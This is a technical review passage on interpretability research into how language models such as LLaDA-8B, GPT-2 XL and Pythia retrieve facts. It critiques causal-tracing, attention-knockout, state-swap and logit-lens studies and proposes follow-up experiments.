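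## Testing whether two peaks are two retrieval steps

In an October 2026 preprint, Guo and colleagues ran a series of tests on a two-peaked causal-tracing profile from the subject tokens of LLaDA-8B, a 32-layer masked diffusion model. They concluded that the model retrieves the fact only at the early peak. Some of their tests support that conclusion, but others would have given almost the same numbers whatever the late layers did.

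### How the two peaks appeared

Guo and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact. Their clean prompt showed the subject and had mask tokens in place of the object, while their corrupted prompt masked both. They restored ten adjacent layers at a time and normalised the effects.

Almost all of the effect was at the subject tokens, with one peak at layers 0–8 and another at layers 18–25. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at both peaks.

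Each of these numbers gives the position of a ten-layer window, not a single layer. If each number marks the middle of its window, as in Meng and colleagues' traces, the windows in the late peak span layers from about 14 to 30. The later tests restored only layers 0–8 and 18–25, so they may have left out some of the layers that produced the peaks.

### Restoring one layer at a time

When Guo and colleagues restored one layer at a time, attention in layer 0 had an effect of about 0.23, and no MLP in either peak exceeded about 0.03. They infer that the late peak is an artefact of restoring a window of layers together, which sums many small contributions.

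The same test counts against treating the early peak as a lookup, as they do. The table compares the largest sum the single-layer results allow with the effect of restoring the MLPs together.

| MLPs restored | Number of layers | Largest possible sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–8 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.917 |
| Layers 18–25 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.207 |

Restoring the late MLPs together has roughly the same effect as the sum of restoring each one alone, while for the early MLPs the joint effect is at least three times that sum. The early peak therefore depends far more on joint restoration, and the small single-layer effects do not justify dismissing the late peak while keeping the early one. A sum of small effects is not necessarily an artefact either, because a model can spread one lookup over several neighbouring MLPs, as Meng and colleagues supposed for GPT-2 XL. However,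 the test shows that no single late layer performs a lookup large enough to restore the answer.

Guo and colleagues also restored different parts of the early block:

| Restored at the subject tokens | Effect |
|---|---|
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |

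They take this to mean that attention in layer 0 merges the wording of the relation into the subject's vectors, and that the MLPs in layers 1–8 then look up the fact. The table alone doesn't establish that order. The separate effects of attention and the MLPs add up to 1.019, slightly more than their joint effect. This suggests that neither depends on the other, but it doesn't rule out that the MLPs depend on attention, because the stored MLP outputs came from a clean run in which the MLPs had already received the clean attention output. Restoring those outputs would work even if the MLPs could not have produced them without it.

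The restricted-attention test is stronger evidence. Layer-0 attention still had an effect of 0.199 when the subject tokens could attend only to the relation, but 0.049 when they could attend only to each other. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues used the subject's vectors to search for matching statements about the same entity. After they subtracted what layer 0 had brought in from the relation tokens, the search still found the right entity every time but chose among four relations no better than chance.

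This makes layer-0 attention look like preparation for a lookup. The relation tokens enter layer 0 with the same vectors in the clean and corrupted runs, because the corruption masks only the subject. The relation-only output can therefore carry information about this particular subject only through how strongly the subject tokens attend to each relation word. Much of the 0.199 could come from raising the probability of every city, or every sport. Inserting the layer-0 attention output from another subject with the same relation would test this. If it helped as much, the effect would not be specific to the fact.

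### Restoring one peak at a time

For 550 facts, Guo and colleagues restored each peak as a block, first using the whole states and then using the MLP and attention outputs separately.

| Restored at the subject tokens | Layers 0–8 | Layers 18–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole states | 0.946 | 1.012 |
| MLP outputs only | 0.917 | 0.207 |
| Attention outputs only | At most 0.389 | 0.073 |

The whole-state results are weak evidence of where the lookup happens. A clean state carries forward whatever the model has computed so far, so both restorations should work as long as the other positions have not yet read the relevant information from the subject. In a smaller test on 194 facts, restoring the whole state at any single layer from about 1 to 24 recovered 0.7 to 0.9 of the lost probability. This plateau is expected when the residual stream carries information forward.

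The MLP results are more informative, and Guo and colleagues stress the ratio of about 4.4 between the two peaks. But the comparison favours the early MLPs. Restoring them lets all the later MLPs, including those in layers 18–25, run on the improved input, so the 0.917 includes anything the late peak adds in response. The 0.207 for the late MLPs includes no such contribution from the early peak, because the early MLPs have already run on a masked subject.

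### Blocking one peak while restoring the other

Two peaks are in series if the late one depends on what the early one produced, and in parallel if each contributes to the answer without the other. Guo and colleagues tested which case holds by restoring one peak and blocking the other, which they held at its values from the corrupted run.

| Restored | Effect | Effect with the other peak blocked |
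|---|---|---|
| Early peak, whole states | 0.946 | 0.019 |
| Early peak, MLPs only | 0.917 | 0.148 |
| Late peak, whole states | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Blocking the late peak almost eliminated the early peak's effect, but blocking the early peak did not change the late peak's effect. The researchers conclude that the peaks are in series, with the early peak as the source of the information and the late peak as a "conduit" that carries it towards the masked answer slot.

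The rest of this subsection, and the next one, are an analysis of these numbers and not findings of the preprint. The whole-state results follow almost entirely from the wiring of a transformer. Leaving out the token index, the state of a subject token after layer 25 is

h(25) = h(17) + a(18) + m(18) + … + a(25) + m(25)

where h(17) contains everything the early layers wrote. Holding h(25) at its corrupted value removes the contributions of layers 18–25, but it also removes h(17). The early peak would lose its effect in the same way if layers 18–25 computed nothing at all.

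Only information that other positions had read from the subject before layer 18 could have survived. The remaining effect was 0.019, so they had read hardly any by then. This finding concerns when the information leaves the subject, not what the late layers do to it.

The other half of the asymmetry is even less informative. Layers 0–8 run before layer 18, so they keep their corrupted values when the experimenter restores only the late peak, and "blocking" them replaces those values with themselves. The runs with and without blocking are therefore identical, so both give 1.012. The clean late states also come from a run in which the early layers worked normally, so this test could not have revealed a dependence on the early peak.

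Blocking the MLPs is a better test, assuming that in this version only the MLP outputs stay at their corrupted values. The early contributions then remain in the residual stream. Together with the results for each peak alone, the test gives four combinations:

| MLPs in layers 0–8 | MLPs in layers 18–25 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0.207 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0.148 |
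| Clean | Free to respond | 0.917 |

Comparing the two middle rows is fairer than comparing 0.917 with 0.207, because each middle row has one clean peak and one corrupted peak. By this measure, the late MLPs have slightly more effect than the early ones.

The table is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the late MLPs only pass information along. The residual stream carries information from layer 8 to layer 25 without the MLPs, so if the late MLPs added nothing useful, freezing them should have done little harm. Instead, freezing them removed 84% of the early peak's effect. Either the late MLPs compute something necessary, or their frozen outputs cause damage.

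Meng and colleagues got a similar result from their severed-MLP test in GPT-2 XL but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They took it as evidence that the later MLPs perform an essential computation. By the same reasoning, the fall from 0.917 to 0.148 would mean that the MLPs in layers 18–25 of LLaDA are part of the recall itself. The two tests freeze different sets of MLPs, but neither can show on its own whether the frozen MLPs were performing a computation or only passing information along.

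### What the late MLPs might be doing

The early MLPs may retrieve the answer and the late ones rewrite it in a form that attention can use. This is the most favourable reading of "conduit". The late MLPs would be necessary, but they would not be a second retrieval step, because the hidden state would already contain the answer.

The late MLPs could also perform a second lookup that depends on the first, as in toy model B, which retrieves the World's Fair and then uses it to find Seattle. Freezing the late MLPs would again remove most of the early peak's effect, so the results of the blocking test fit both possibilities.

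A third explanation is that the frozen outputs give the rest of the network wrong information about the subject. This is a particular risk with masks, because LLaDA predicts the masked subject tokens in the corrupted run, and the late MLPs at those positions may be helping to predict a name. Putting their outputs into a state that describes the Space Needle would then add evidence for some other subject, which alone could make the answer disappear.

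If so, the late peak would arise partly because restoring clean MLP outputs in layers 18–25 removes the wrong guess, whether or not those MLPs normally contribute to recall.

Measuring effects as probabilities can also make two independent contributions look as if each needs the other. Effects of 0.148 and 0.207 for the two peaks separately and 0.917 for both can come from two independent contributions to the log-odds of an answer, once these are converted to probabilities.

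Suppose, for illustration, that the answer has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.01 in the corrupted run. Effects of 0.148 and 0.207 then correspond to gains of 2.4 and 2.7 in log-odds. Adding the two gains gives a probability of 0.62 and a normalised effect of 1.03, so the observed 0.917 would require no cooperation. If the corrupted probability were 0.05, the same calculation would give a normalised effect of only 0.56, and reaching 0.917 would require some cooperation. Averages over many facts don't convert exactly, but the example shows why the results should also include logits.

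### The handoff to the answer slot

Guo and colleagues also ran the trace at the masked answer slot, using the same 194 facts as in the single-state test. Nearly all of the effect was at the subject until about layer 24. Between layers 25 and 28, the effect fell sharply at the subject and rose at the answer slot, and in the last layers it was entirely at the answer slot.

The architecture guarantees the final value of 1 at the answer slot, but not when the information moves there. In LLaDA, the transfer begins just where the late MLP peak ends, though it could have happened gradually over twenty layers. This timing is consistent with the late MLPs preparing the result for attention to move. It is equally consistent with a second lookup, since a lookup at the subject also has to finish before attention moves the result.

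MLPs at the answer slot have their largest effect around layer 27. Guo and colleagues describe this as local readout, which may be right, but a lookup at the answer slot would also produce an MLP effect just after the information arrives. Tests that restore or block only the subject tokens can't rule out such a lookup, so the number of peaks at the subject may not equal the number of retrieval steps in the model.

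### Other traces of LLaDA and Dream

Guo and colleagues repeated the trace on 432 facts in Dream-7B, the other masked diffusion model, and report the same pipeline. The evidence is good for an early site at the subject and a late shift to the answer slot, but much weaker for a second peak at the subject. In Dream, the effect of the subject's whole state was highest around layer 5 and stayed elevated until about layer 20, which is closer to one peak with a long shoulder. The clear later peak, at layers 18–23 with an effect of about 0.20, came from attention at the relation tokens. It can't count as a replication of LLaDA's late peak because it differs in both token position and module.

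Attention at Dream's subject tokens reached about 0.25 and was spread over layers 0–5 rather than concentrated in layer 0. Dream may have inherited this pattern from Qwen2.5, in which the subject can't attend to a relation that comes after it. The early attention therefore doesn't prove that Dream merges the relation into the subject there, although it may have learned to do so during diffusion training.

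A variant of the experiment, run on 156 facts in LLaDA, masked the subject and showed the object. MLPs at the object then had an effect of about 0.9 in layers 0–8, and attention reached about 0.45 in layer 0. Guo and colleagues describe no late MLP peak at the object. If LLaDA regularly used a second lookup in layers 18–25 for recall, we might expect to see it here too, though recalling a subject from an object may use different steps.

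Two other groups traced LLaDA and found a single region at the subject:

| Trace | Corruption | Restored states | Region with the main effect at the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Masked subject | Ten layers at the subject tokens | Layers 0–8 and 18–25 |
| Park and Jo | Noise | Ten layers at one token at a time | Early to middle layers, at the last subject token |
| Yao and colleagues | Noise | One layer at the subject tokens, in one denoising step | Layers 8–19 |

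*TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) followed the model through eight denoising steps, in which it gradually replaces masks with words. Yao and colleagues restored a state in one step and measured the log-probability of the answer in later steps. The effect was strongest in layers 8–19, which lie mostly in the gap between the two peaks that Guo and colleagues found. But the two traces measure different things, because each denoising step is a new pass through the network, and a restored state can affect a later step only through the words that the model has filled in meanwhile. Yao and colleagues also averaged over only eight facts, too few to settle how many peaks there are.

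Park and Jo's trace is the closer comparison. They also used ten-layer windows, so window width doesn't explain why they describe one region and Guo and colleagues describe two. The difference might come from the type of corruption. A noised name still occupies its place in the sentence, whereas a masked name leaves a blank for the model to fill, so the late peak could partly reflect the removal of wrong guesses. The difference could also come from the number of tokens restored together. Park and Jo restored one token position at a time, whereas Guo and colleagues appear to have restored all the subject tokens at once. Changing one of these settings at a time would show which one produces the second peak.

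Park and Jo also have evidence on whether the late MLPs are necessary. Setting MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero did the most damage in the early to middle layers, and the damage declined towards the later ones. They then estimated each MLP's importance by multiplying its output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which approximates the effect of a small change. When they summed these scores over ten-layer windows, the resulting ranking of layers in LLaDA had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from causal tracing.

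Neither method gave evidence of a second region. Setting outputs to zero doesn't insert a guess about a masked name, so this result favours interference as an explanation for at least part of the fall from 0.917 to 0.148. The result isn't proof, because zeroing outputs at the last subject token leaves the late MLPs at the other subject tokens intact.

### Interventions that would decide

Interference is the easiest explanation to test. The experimenter repeats the MLP blocking but freezes the late MLP outputs at neutral values, such as their average over many visible subjects with the same relation. If the effect of the early peak stays near 0.9, the original drop came mainly from the wrong signal, and the late MLPs add little that is specific to the fact. If the effect falls to around 0.15 again, recall depends on something the late MLPs do.

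To test whether the two peaks act in series or in parallel, the experimenter needs late MLP outputs computed without the early MLPs' normal contribution. The experimenter runs LLaDA on the intact subject, holds the MLPs in layers 0–8 at their corrupted values, and records the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18–25. The experimenter then inserts these outputs into the corrupted run and compares the effect with 0.207. An effect of about the same size would mean that the late MLPs can work without the early ones, as in a parallel lookup. An effect near zero would suggest a series, but the early MLPs may also help to assemble the name, in which case the late MLPs might depend on the name rather than on a retrieved fact.

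Mixing two subjects avoids some of that difficulty. An experiment could give the late MLPs a state that combines the early MLP outputs for the Space Needle with everything else from a building in Portland. The late MLPs' outputs should support Seattle if they only pass on what the early MLPs retrieved, and Portland if they look up the city from the building's name, at least to the extent that the name reaches them without going through the early MLPs.

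This is a form of path patching. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used the method to find which earlier attention heads a later head relied on. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* recommends changing the routes that should be unimportant under a hypothesis and checking that the output stays the same. The conduit hypothesis can be tested this way because it predicts that once the early MLPs have run, changing the name in the rest of the state should barely affect the late MLPs.

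A second lookup that depends on the first would pass that check too. If the early outputs contain the World's Fair, the late MLPs will support Seattle no matter what name is in the rest of the state. To distinguish this case from a conduit, the experimenter has to check whether the state after layer 17 already contains "Seattle". If the late MLPs only rewrite the city, a simple decoder trained on some landmarks and tested on others should find it there. If the decoder succeeds only after layer 25, a second lookup becomes more likely, although the late MLPs may just have made the city easier to decode.

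A further intervention avoids the decoder's limits. The experimenter estimates the difference between the model's hidden states for landmarks in Seattle and those in Portland, and uses it to change the city in the Space Needle's hidden state after layer 17. If the late MLPs amplify or rewrite the city already in the state, they would then support Portland, but if they look the city up from the World's Fair, they would keep adding support for Seattle. The test works only if the intervention changes the city without changing the information about the fair, which the experimenter can check by asking the model about the fair.

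### The tests in order

The tests are most useful when the questions that take the least work to answer are settled first. Each test should use the same facts, with results reported in both probabilities and logits.

1. **Reproduce both peaks.** Use a second kind of corruption and look at single facts as well as the average. Even the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL shrank when Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects instead of adding noise. If one of the peaks depends on the corruption, explain that first.
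2. **Separate the modules.** Restore MLP and attention outputs on their own, since whole states also contain everything that earlier layers wrote.
3. **Restore single layers and compare their sum with the joint effect.** Apply the same standard to both peaks. Small single effects point to work spread over several layers, but they don't show that a peak is unreal.
4. **Fill in all four combinations of clean and corrupted MLPs.** Where both peaks should be clean, insert stored outputs for both. Otherwise the early peak gets credit for what the late one does in response.
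5. **Repeat the blocking with neutral values.** If blocking the late peak no longer does much harm, there is little reason to look for a second retrieval step there.
6. **Test whether the late peak needs the early one.** Store its outputs from a run with the early peak blocked, then mix the states of two subjects. If the late MLPs still support the right answer without the early ones, the peaks are probably two lookups in parallel.
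7. **If the peaks are in series, look for the answer between them.** Use a decoder first, then change the answer in the intermediate state. Two retrieval steps in series require the late MLPs to add information about the answer that the state did not hold before.
8. **Trace the readout position.** Find the layers in which the information arrives, and apply steps 2 to 7 to any MLP peak that follows.

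## Following information from the subject to the answer

A peak at the readout position may occur because the model looks up the fact there or because it retrieved the fact elsewhere and moved the result there. Telling these apart requires finding out what information reaches that position and in which layers. One way is to block attention between two chosen positions and see whether the model still gives the answer.

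### Blocking attention between positions

Geva and colleagues introduced this intervention, called attention knockout, and used it on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". To stop "by" from attending to "Music", the experimenter applies the same masking that hides later tokens, in every head of the chosen layers. The rest of the network runs normally. If "Apple" becomes less likely, the prediction depended on information that the last token reads directly from "Music" in those layers.

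Causal tracing corrupts the prompt and shows which hidden states hold enough information to restore the answer. Attention knockout leaves the prompt intact and blocks attention between chosen positions, so it shows where information travels.

Geva and colleagues used CounterFact prompts that the models answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked attention in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking its attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45% in earlier layers.

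The order held for windows of up to 21 layers. With single-layer windows, blocking the relation tokens in GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect, so the model probably reads the relation over several layers. Subject information reached the last token in the same layers whether the subject came before or after the relation.

Part of each drop is unrelated to the fact, because blocking attention to a prompt's first token harms GPT models whatever that token is, and in many CounterFact prompts it belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%, although clear peaks remained for both subject and relation tokens. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a variant that always leaves the first and current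 tokens visible to keep the model working in a fairly normal range. Researchers applying attention knockout to facts should at least report the result with the first token visible.

Information can also move between tokens indirectly. If it moves from "Music" to "owned" in layer 5 and from "owned" to "by" in layer 20, blocking the direct route from "Music" to "by" does not stop the transfer. Attention knockout can therefore miss a transfer, and a drop in the answer's probability after blocking the relation tokens may partly reflect subject information that had already moved to those tokens.

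The late transfer from the subject seen in GPT models also occurs in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are state space models rather than transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the method to these models. Cutting the flow from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers again made the correct answer less likely.

However, a strong flow from the subject does not mean that the model retrieved the right fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of the vectors that attention carries from the subject to the last token in LLaMA-3-8B. These vectors were large in the middle layers both for correct answers and for hallucinations that draw on what the model associates with the subject.

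### What the last token finds at the subject

Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's vector contains when information moves from it to the last token. They converted the vector at the last subject token into a score for each token in the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the high-scoring tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the network and came close to 50% in the layers where information moves from the subject to the last token.

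To find where these tokens came from, they set module outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time. Removing early MLPs reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. They call this stage subject enrichment, because the MLPs add many properties of the subject before the model selects one. The measure counts any related word, so it doesn't show that the requested property was among those added.

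Geva et al. (2023) looked for where the answer reaches the last token. For each layer, they converted the attention output at that token into vocabulary scores and checked whether the model's eventual answer ranked first. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The attention rate fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the other tokens.

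Geva and colleagues derived a three-step mechanism from these results. Early MLPs enrich the subject's representation, information about the relation moves to the last token, and attention then extracts the requested property from the enriched representation. The first step is a good candidate for a retrieval step, the second is a transfer, and the third is harder to classify.

One reason to treat extraction as a second lookup is that, in cases where attention put the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector had been only about 1,000. In 30.2% of these cases, the weights of some head also mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple". These mappings are approximate, because Geva and colleagues calculated them from token embeddings, whereas the heads read vectors that earlier layers have transformed.

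The low rank doesn't by itself show that the head adds "Apple". In "Beats Music is owned by", the position of "Music" can't attend to "owned", so "Apple" is ranked there against every other property of the service and against words unrelated to ownership. A head that only picks the company out of this mixture would improve the rank of "Apple" as much as one that adds it. Comparing "Apple" with other companies at that position would be more informative. If it already ranks first among them, the head has little to add.

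The heads also depend on enrichment of the subject's vector, whether they carry the result of that enrichment or use it for a further lookup. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the vector from an early layer instead, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

### Swapping the last token between prompts

Attention knockout shows that the relation matters earlier than the subject, but not how the last token can use the relation at that point. Agarwal (2026), in the ICML interpretability workshop paper *Relation Before Entity*, tested this by moving the last token's state from one prompt to another. If the receiving prompt is "The capital of France is", a state from "The official language of France is" changes the relation, and the transfer succeeds if the model answers "French". A state from "The capital of Japan is" changes the entity, and the transfer succeeds if the model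 answers "Tokyo".

Agarwal tested every second layer of four models. The relation or the entity counts as in control from the first of two consecutive tested layers where swaps succeed more than 40% of the time. The last column shows the gap with a 50% threshold.

| Model | Layers in model | Relation in control from | Entity in control from | Gap | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
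| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The relation started at an earlier layer than the entity in every model at all four thresholds from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Between the lowest and highest thresholds, the entity's starting layer moved by at most two layers and the relation's by eight to ten. On average, then, the entity curve rises abruptly and the relation curve gradually. But the relation curve averages six pairs of relations, so its gradual rise could also come from sharp changes at different layers for different pairs.

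The model would also output "French" if the swapped state already contained that word. To test for this, Agarwal took the state from "The official language of Japan is" instead. If the state had carried a finished answer, the model would have output "Japanese". At the layer where this control worked best in each model, the model output the equivalent of "French" 79% to 86% of the time and the other prompt's answer at most 11% of the time.

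This control is the experiment's best evidence for separate stages. In the middle layers, the last token encodes that the answer should be a language, and later layers combine this with the country in the receiving prompt. The control also shows that the position of "France" does not fix the answer as "Paris", even though it can attend to the earlier word "capital". Either that position holds several properties of France, or the model finds the language only after the last token has attended to "France".

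When the two prompts differed in both relation and entity, states from the middle layers mostly produced the new relation's answer for the old country ("French"), and states from late layers produced the other prompt's complete answer ("Japanese"). Random vectors produced either result at most 0.8% of the time, and restoring a prompt's own state left the answer unchanged at least 99.2% of the time. In late layers, states from unrelated prompts overwrote the answer at rates as high as 92% to 97%, depending on the model, but they transferred a relation in at most 3% of cases. The earlier relation effect therefore seems specific to states from related prompts, while a late state can change the answer to almost any prompt.

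That last result doesn't show what information arrives late. A state that makes the model output "Tokyo" may contain the finished answer, or it may contain "Japan" and "capital", with the lookup still to be done. Agarwal describes the change as the entity taking control, but the swaps don't distinguish these cases. Freezing the later MLPs at the last token would help distinguish them, provided that the frozen values don't favour another city. If the model still output "Tokyo", those MLPs would not be needed for the lookup.

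### Patching the entity's own position

To test whether information about the entity is absent until late in the network, Agarwal used 83 records to compare two swaps between prompts with the same relation and different entities. One swap replaced the state at the last token, and the other replaced the state at the entity's token, such as "France".

In the early and middle layers, swapping the entity's token changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while swapping the last token did so about 2.4% of the time (two records). In late layers, swapping the last token changed the answer in 88% to 97% of cases, and swapping the entity's token did so in only 2% to 4%. The reversal happened around layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 24 to 26 in Phi-2 and 32 in Qwen2.5-3B, close to the layers where the entity took control in the first experiment.

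The architecture fixes the results at the first and last layers, as it does for the subject and readout profiles of a causal trace. The only findings are therefore the layer where the reversal happens and how sharp it is.

Agarwal concludes that the delay reflects "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The evidence for delayed routing is strong, because nearly all the information needed to change the answer stays at the entity's token until late in the network. The evidence doesn't rule out delayed knowledge if "knowledge" means the capital. An early state that represents Japan lets the model retrieve Tokyo later, but it doesn't have to contain Tokyo. A model would pass this test whether it retrieved the capital at the entity's token in layer 3 or layer 15.

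Agarwal also calculated directions in the model's vector space that represent a change of relation or entity, and added them at the last token. In the middle layers, relation directions produced the intended answer 62% to 77% of the time, and entity directions 1% to 25%. In late layers, entity directions succeeded more often (43% to 95%), but relation directions still worked 41% to 76% of the time. The relation therefore remains usable after the entity has arrived, so the two stages overlap.

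The prompts limit how far the result applies to factual recall. Five of the eight prompt families concern grammar or vocabulary, such as past tenses and opposites. The other three cover facts in the usual sense (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols) and contain 78 of the 171 prompts. All eight templates place the relation before the entity, unlike most examples in research on causal tracing. Agarwal tested models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and did not identify the attention heads that move the information. Geva and colleagues found the same order using a different method and different models, and this agreement is more persuasive than any single layer number.

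### Parallel contributions to one answer

Even if the model uses the relation early and the subject late, the later step need not use the result of the earlier one. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda argue that the model adds up several partial answers. They studied Pythia-2.8B with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

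Their method, direct logit attribution, uses the fact that the final vector is a sum of module outputs. Apart from a normalisation step, the conversion from this vector to vocabulary scores is linear, so the researchers can convert each output separately and see how much it adds to the score of "Italy". They can also split a head's output by the tokens that it reads from. They found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

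| Component | Tokens whose scores it raises | Share of the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Properties of the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome" | 18% |
| Relation heads | Answers of the right kind, such as "Italy" and "Spain" | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% |
| MLPs | Answers of the right kind | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the score. They also count only what each component adds directly to the output, so they omit the contribution of the MLPs that enrich the subject representation earlier.

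The output of subject heads usually doesn't depend on the question. For example, some raise the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the scores of many sports or many countries, depending on the question, regardless of the subject. The correct answer can rank first overall even if neither type of head ranks it first, because it is the only answer that both types support.

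To check that these contributions matter, Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct path from each kind of component to the output, which prevents later components from compensating. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the answer, rose in every case. Removing relation heads raised it by 710% for countries and 11% for the main nutrient in a food. Removing subject heads raised it by 250% for countries and 17% for sports.

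Relation heads and MLPs together supply 54% of the score, but their contribution hardly depends on the subject, so the four contributions are not four separate lookups of the fact. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance did not drop on average. For countries, one of two measures fell slightly.

A causal trace that corrupts only the subject leaves the relation's contributions to the answer almost unchanged, so restoring them recovers very little. The relation can therefore supply much of the answer's score without producing a peak. Subject heads do depend on the corrupted name, but several of them can read the same information. In Pythia-2.8B, heads in layers 16, 21 and 22 all extract "basketball" for Michael Jordan. These heads could produce two attention peaks at the last token in a trace that restored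 one layer at a time, even if the MLPs had looked up the sport only once.

The additive account also offers another explanation for Agarwal's swaps. Geva and colleagues describe the relation as a query that determines what attention extracts from the subject. If so, swapping in a state that encodes a request for a language makes the heads extract "French" instead of "Paris". On the additive account, the heads may extract "France", "Paris" and "French" in either case, and the swapped state raises the scores of all languages. Under both accounts, the model should answer "French" after a swap in the middle layers. To distinguish them, an experimenter could swap the relation and record what the heads write from the position of "France". If their output hardly changes, the selection happens by addition.

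Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them for country-related properties. This favours addition in Pythia-2.8B, but the separation was less clean in Pythia-6.9B, where a relation head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. Subject information had already spread to those tokens. The two accounts may therefore describe one process that combines both mechanisms in different proportions.

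### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

Another way to find the layer at which the answer appears is to decode the state after each layer as if it were the final state. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final normalisation to an intermediate state and converting the result into vocabulary scores. The tuned lens first applies a small correction trained for each layer, because earlier layers may represent a word differently from the final one.

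In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) applied the logit lens to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and recorded the first layer at which the first token of a correct answer entered the model's top ten predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, 93.4% of the answers did not enter the top ten before the last layer. The figure was 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 27% for Mistral-7B. Gao calls this "late crystallization" and concludes that facts become explicit abruptly at the end of the network.

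The measure can't support that conclusion for all these answers, because it assigns the last layer to any answer that never enters the top ten. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer on only 22% of the questions in the multiple-choice version of the test, so many of the answers classed as late may never have entered the top ten. The same problem appears in a control experiment on sentiment classification, where Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B could not do the task without examples, yet the measure classed 100% of their answers as late. Gao excludes these two models from the comparison, but the factual results still include questions that a model gets wrong.

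Gao also checked Qwen2.5-7B with the tuned lens and found almost the same share of late answers, 85.7%. But the published averages imply that the remaining answers first appeared around layer 23 on average with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens. The check therefore supports the share of late answers, but not the timing of the others.

With other prompts, the answer appears in earlier layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens on factual recall and found that one-token answers first appeared around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. For longer answers, the first token appeared around layer 25 in both models. These results are more consistent with information moving to the last token during the second half of the network than with the answer appearing suddenly at the very end.

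A correct answer that first appears among the top ten tokens in a late layer may have built up gradually. Suppose its score rises by one unit in every layer and a token needs a score of 25 to enter the top ten. The answer then appears at layer 25, although that layer contributed no more than any other. A plot of the answer's score against layer would show this steady growth, which a rank threshold hides, and would fit the additive account.

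The lens can also miss information that the model already uses. In one of Geva and colleagues' examples from GPT-2 XL, the leading tokens at the last token of "Mark Messier", an ice hockey player, included "Jr" and "era" at layer 25, while "hockey" and "NHL" were prominent at layer 35. But in Meng and colleagues' severed-MLP test, states at the subject on average no longer needed the MLPs above about layer 18. This is only one example, but a fact may become readable well after the layer where the model retrieved it.

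### Stages, lookups or both

Together, attention knockout and Agarwal's swaps support the stage claim much better than a causal-tracing profile does. They show that the last token can hold the relation before it holds enough information about the subject to determine the answer. A trace that corrupts only the subject has little or no peak where the relation arrives, so it can have fewer peaks than there are stages.

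The same experiments don't establish two lookups. The strongest candidate for a lookup is still the step where MLPs enrich the subject, with attention extracting the result later. Chughtai and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues (2023), who showed that a linear decoder can read such facts from the enriched subject. When the decoder works on subjects it wasn't trained on, a head that copies the answer to the last token performs no further retrieval step.

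For facts that the decoder can't read at the subject, the attention heads or the MLPs at the last token may add what is missing. The most concrete evidence for this is the heads that map "iPod" to "Apple" in their own weights. An experimenter could sort facts by whether the decoder succeeds at the subject and trace the two groups separately. If late attention adds the answer only for the facts the decoder can't read, the number of lookups differs between facts, and an average profile would mix the two groups.

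The names researchers give to stages don't reliably indicate whether a stage involves a separate lookup. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, also describe three phases, but they place "object retrieval and reranking" in the second, after the model has enriched the subject and spread the result to other tokens. They found that models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to choose the right item in that phase. If a phase only ranks candidates already present in the network's state, it is selecting among them rather than performing a second lookup, even if its name includes "retrieval".

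## Redundant routes and the evidence from weight editing

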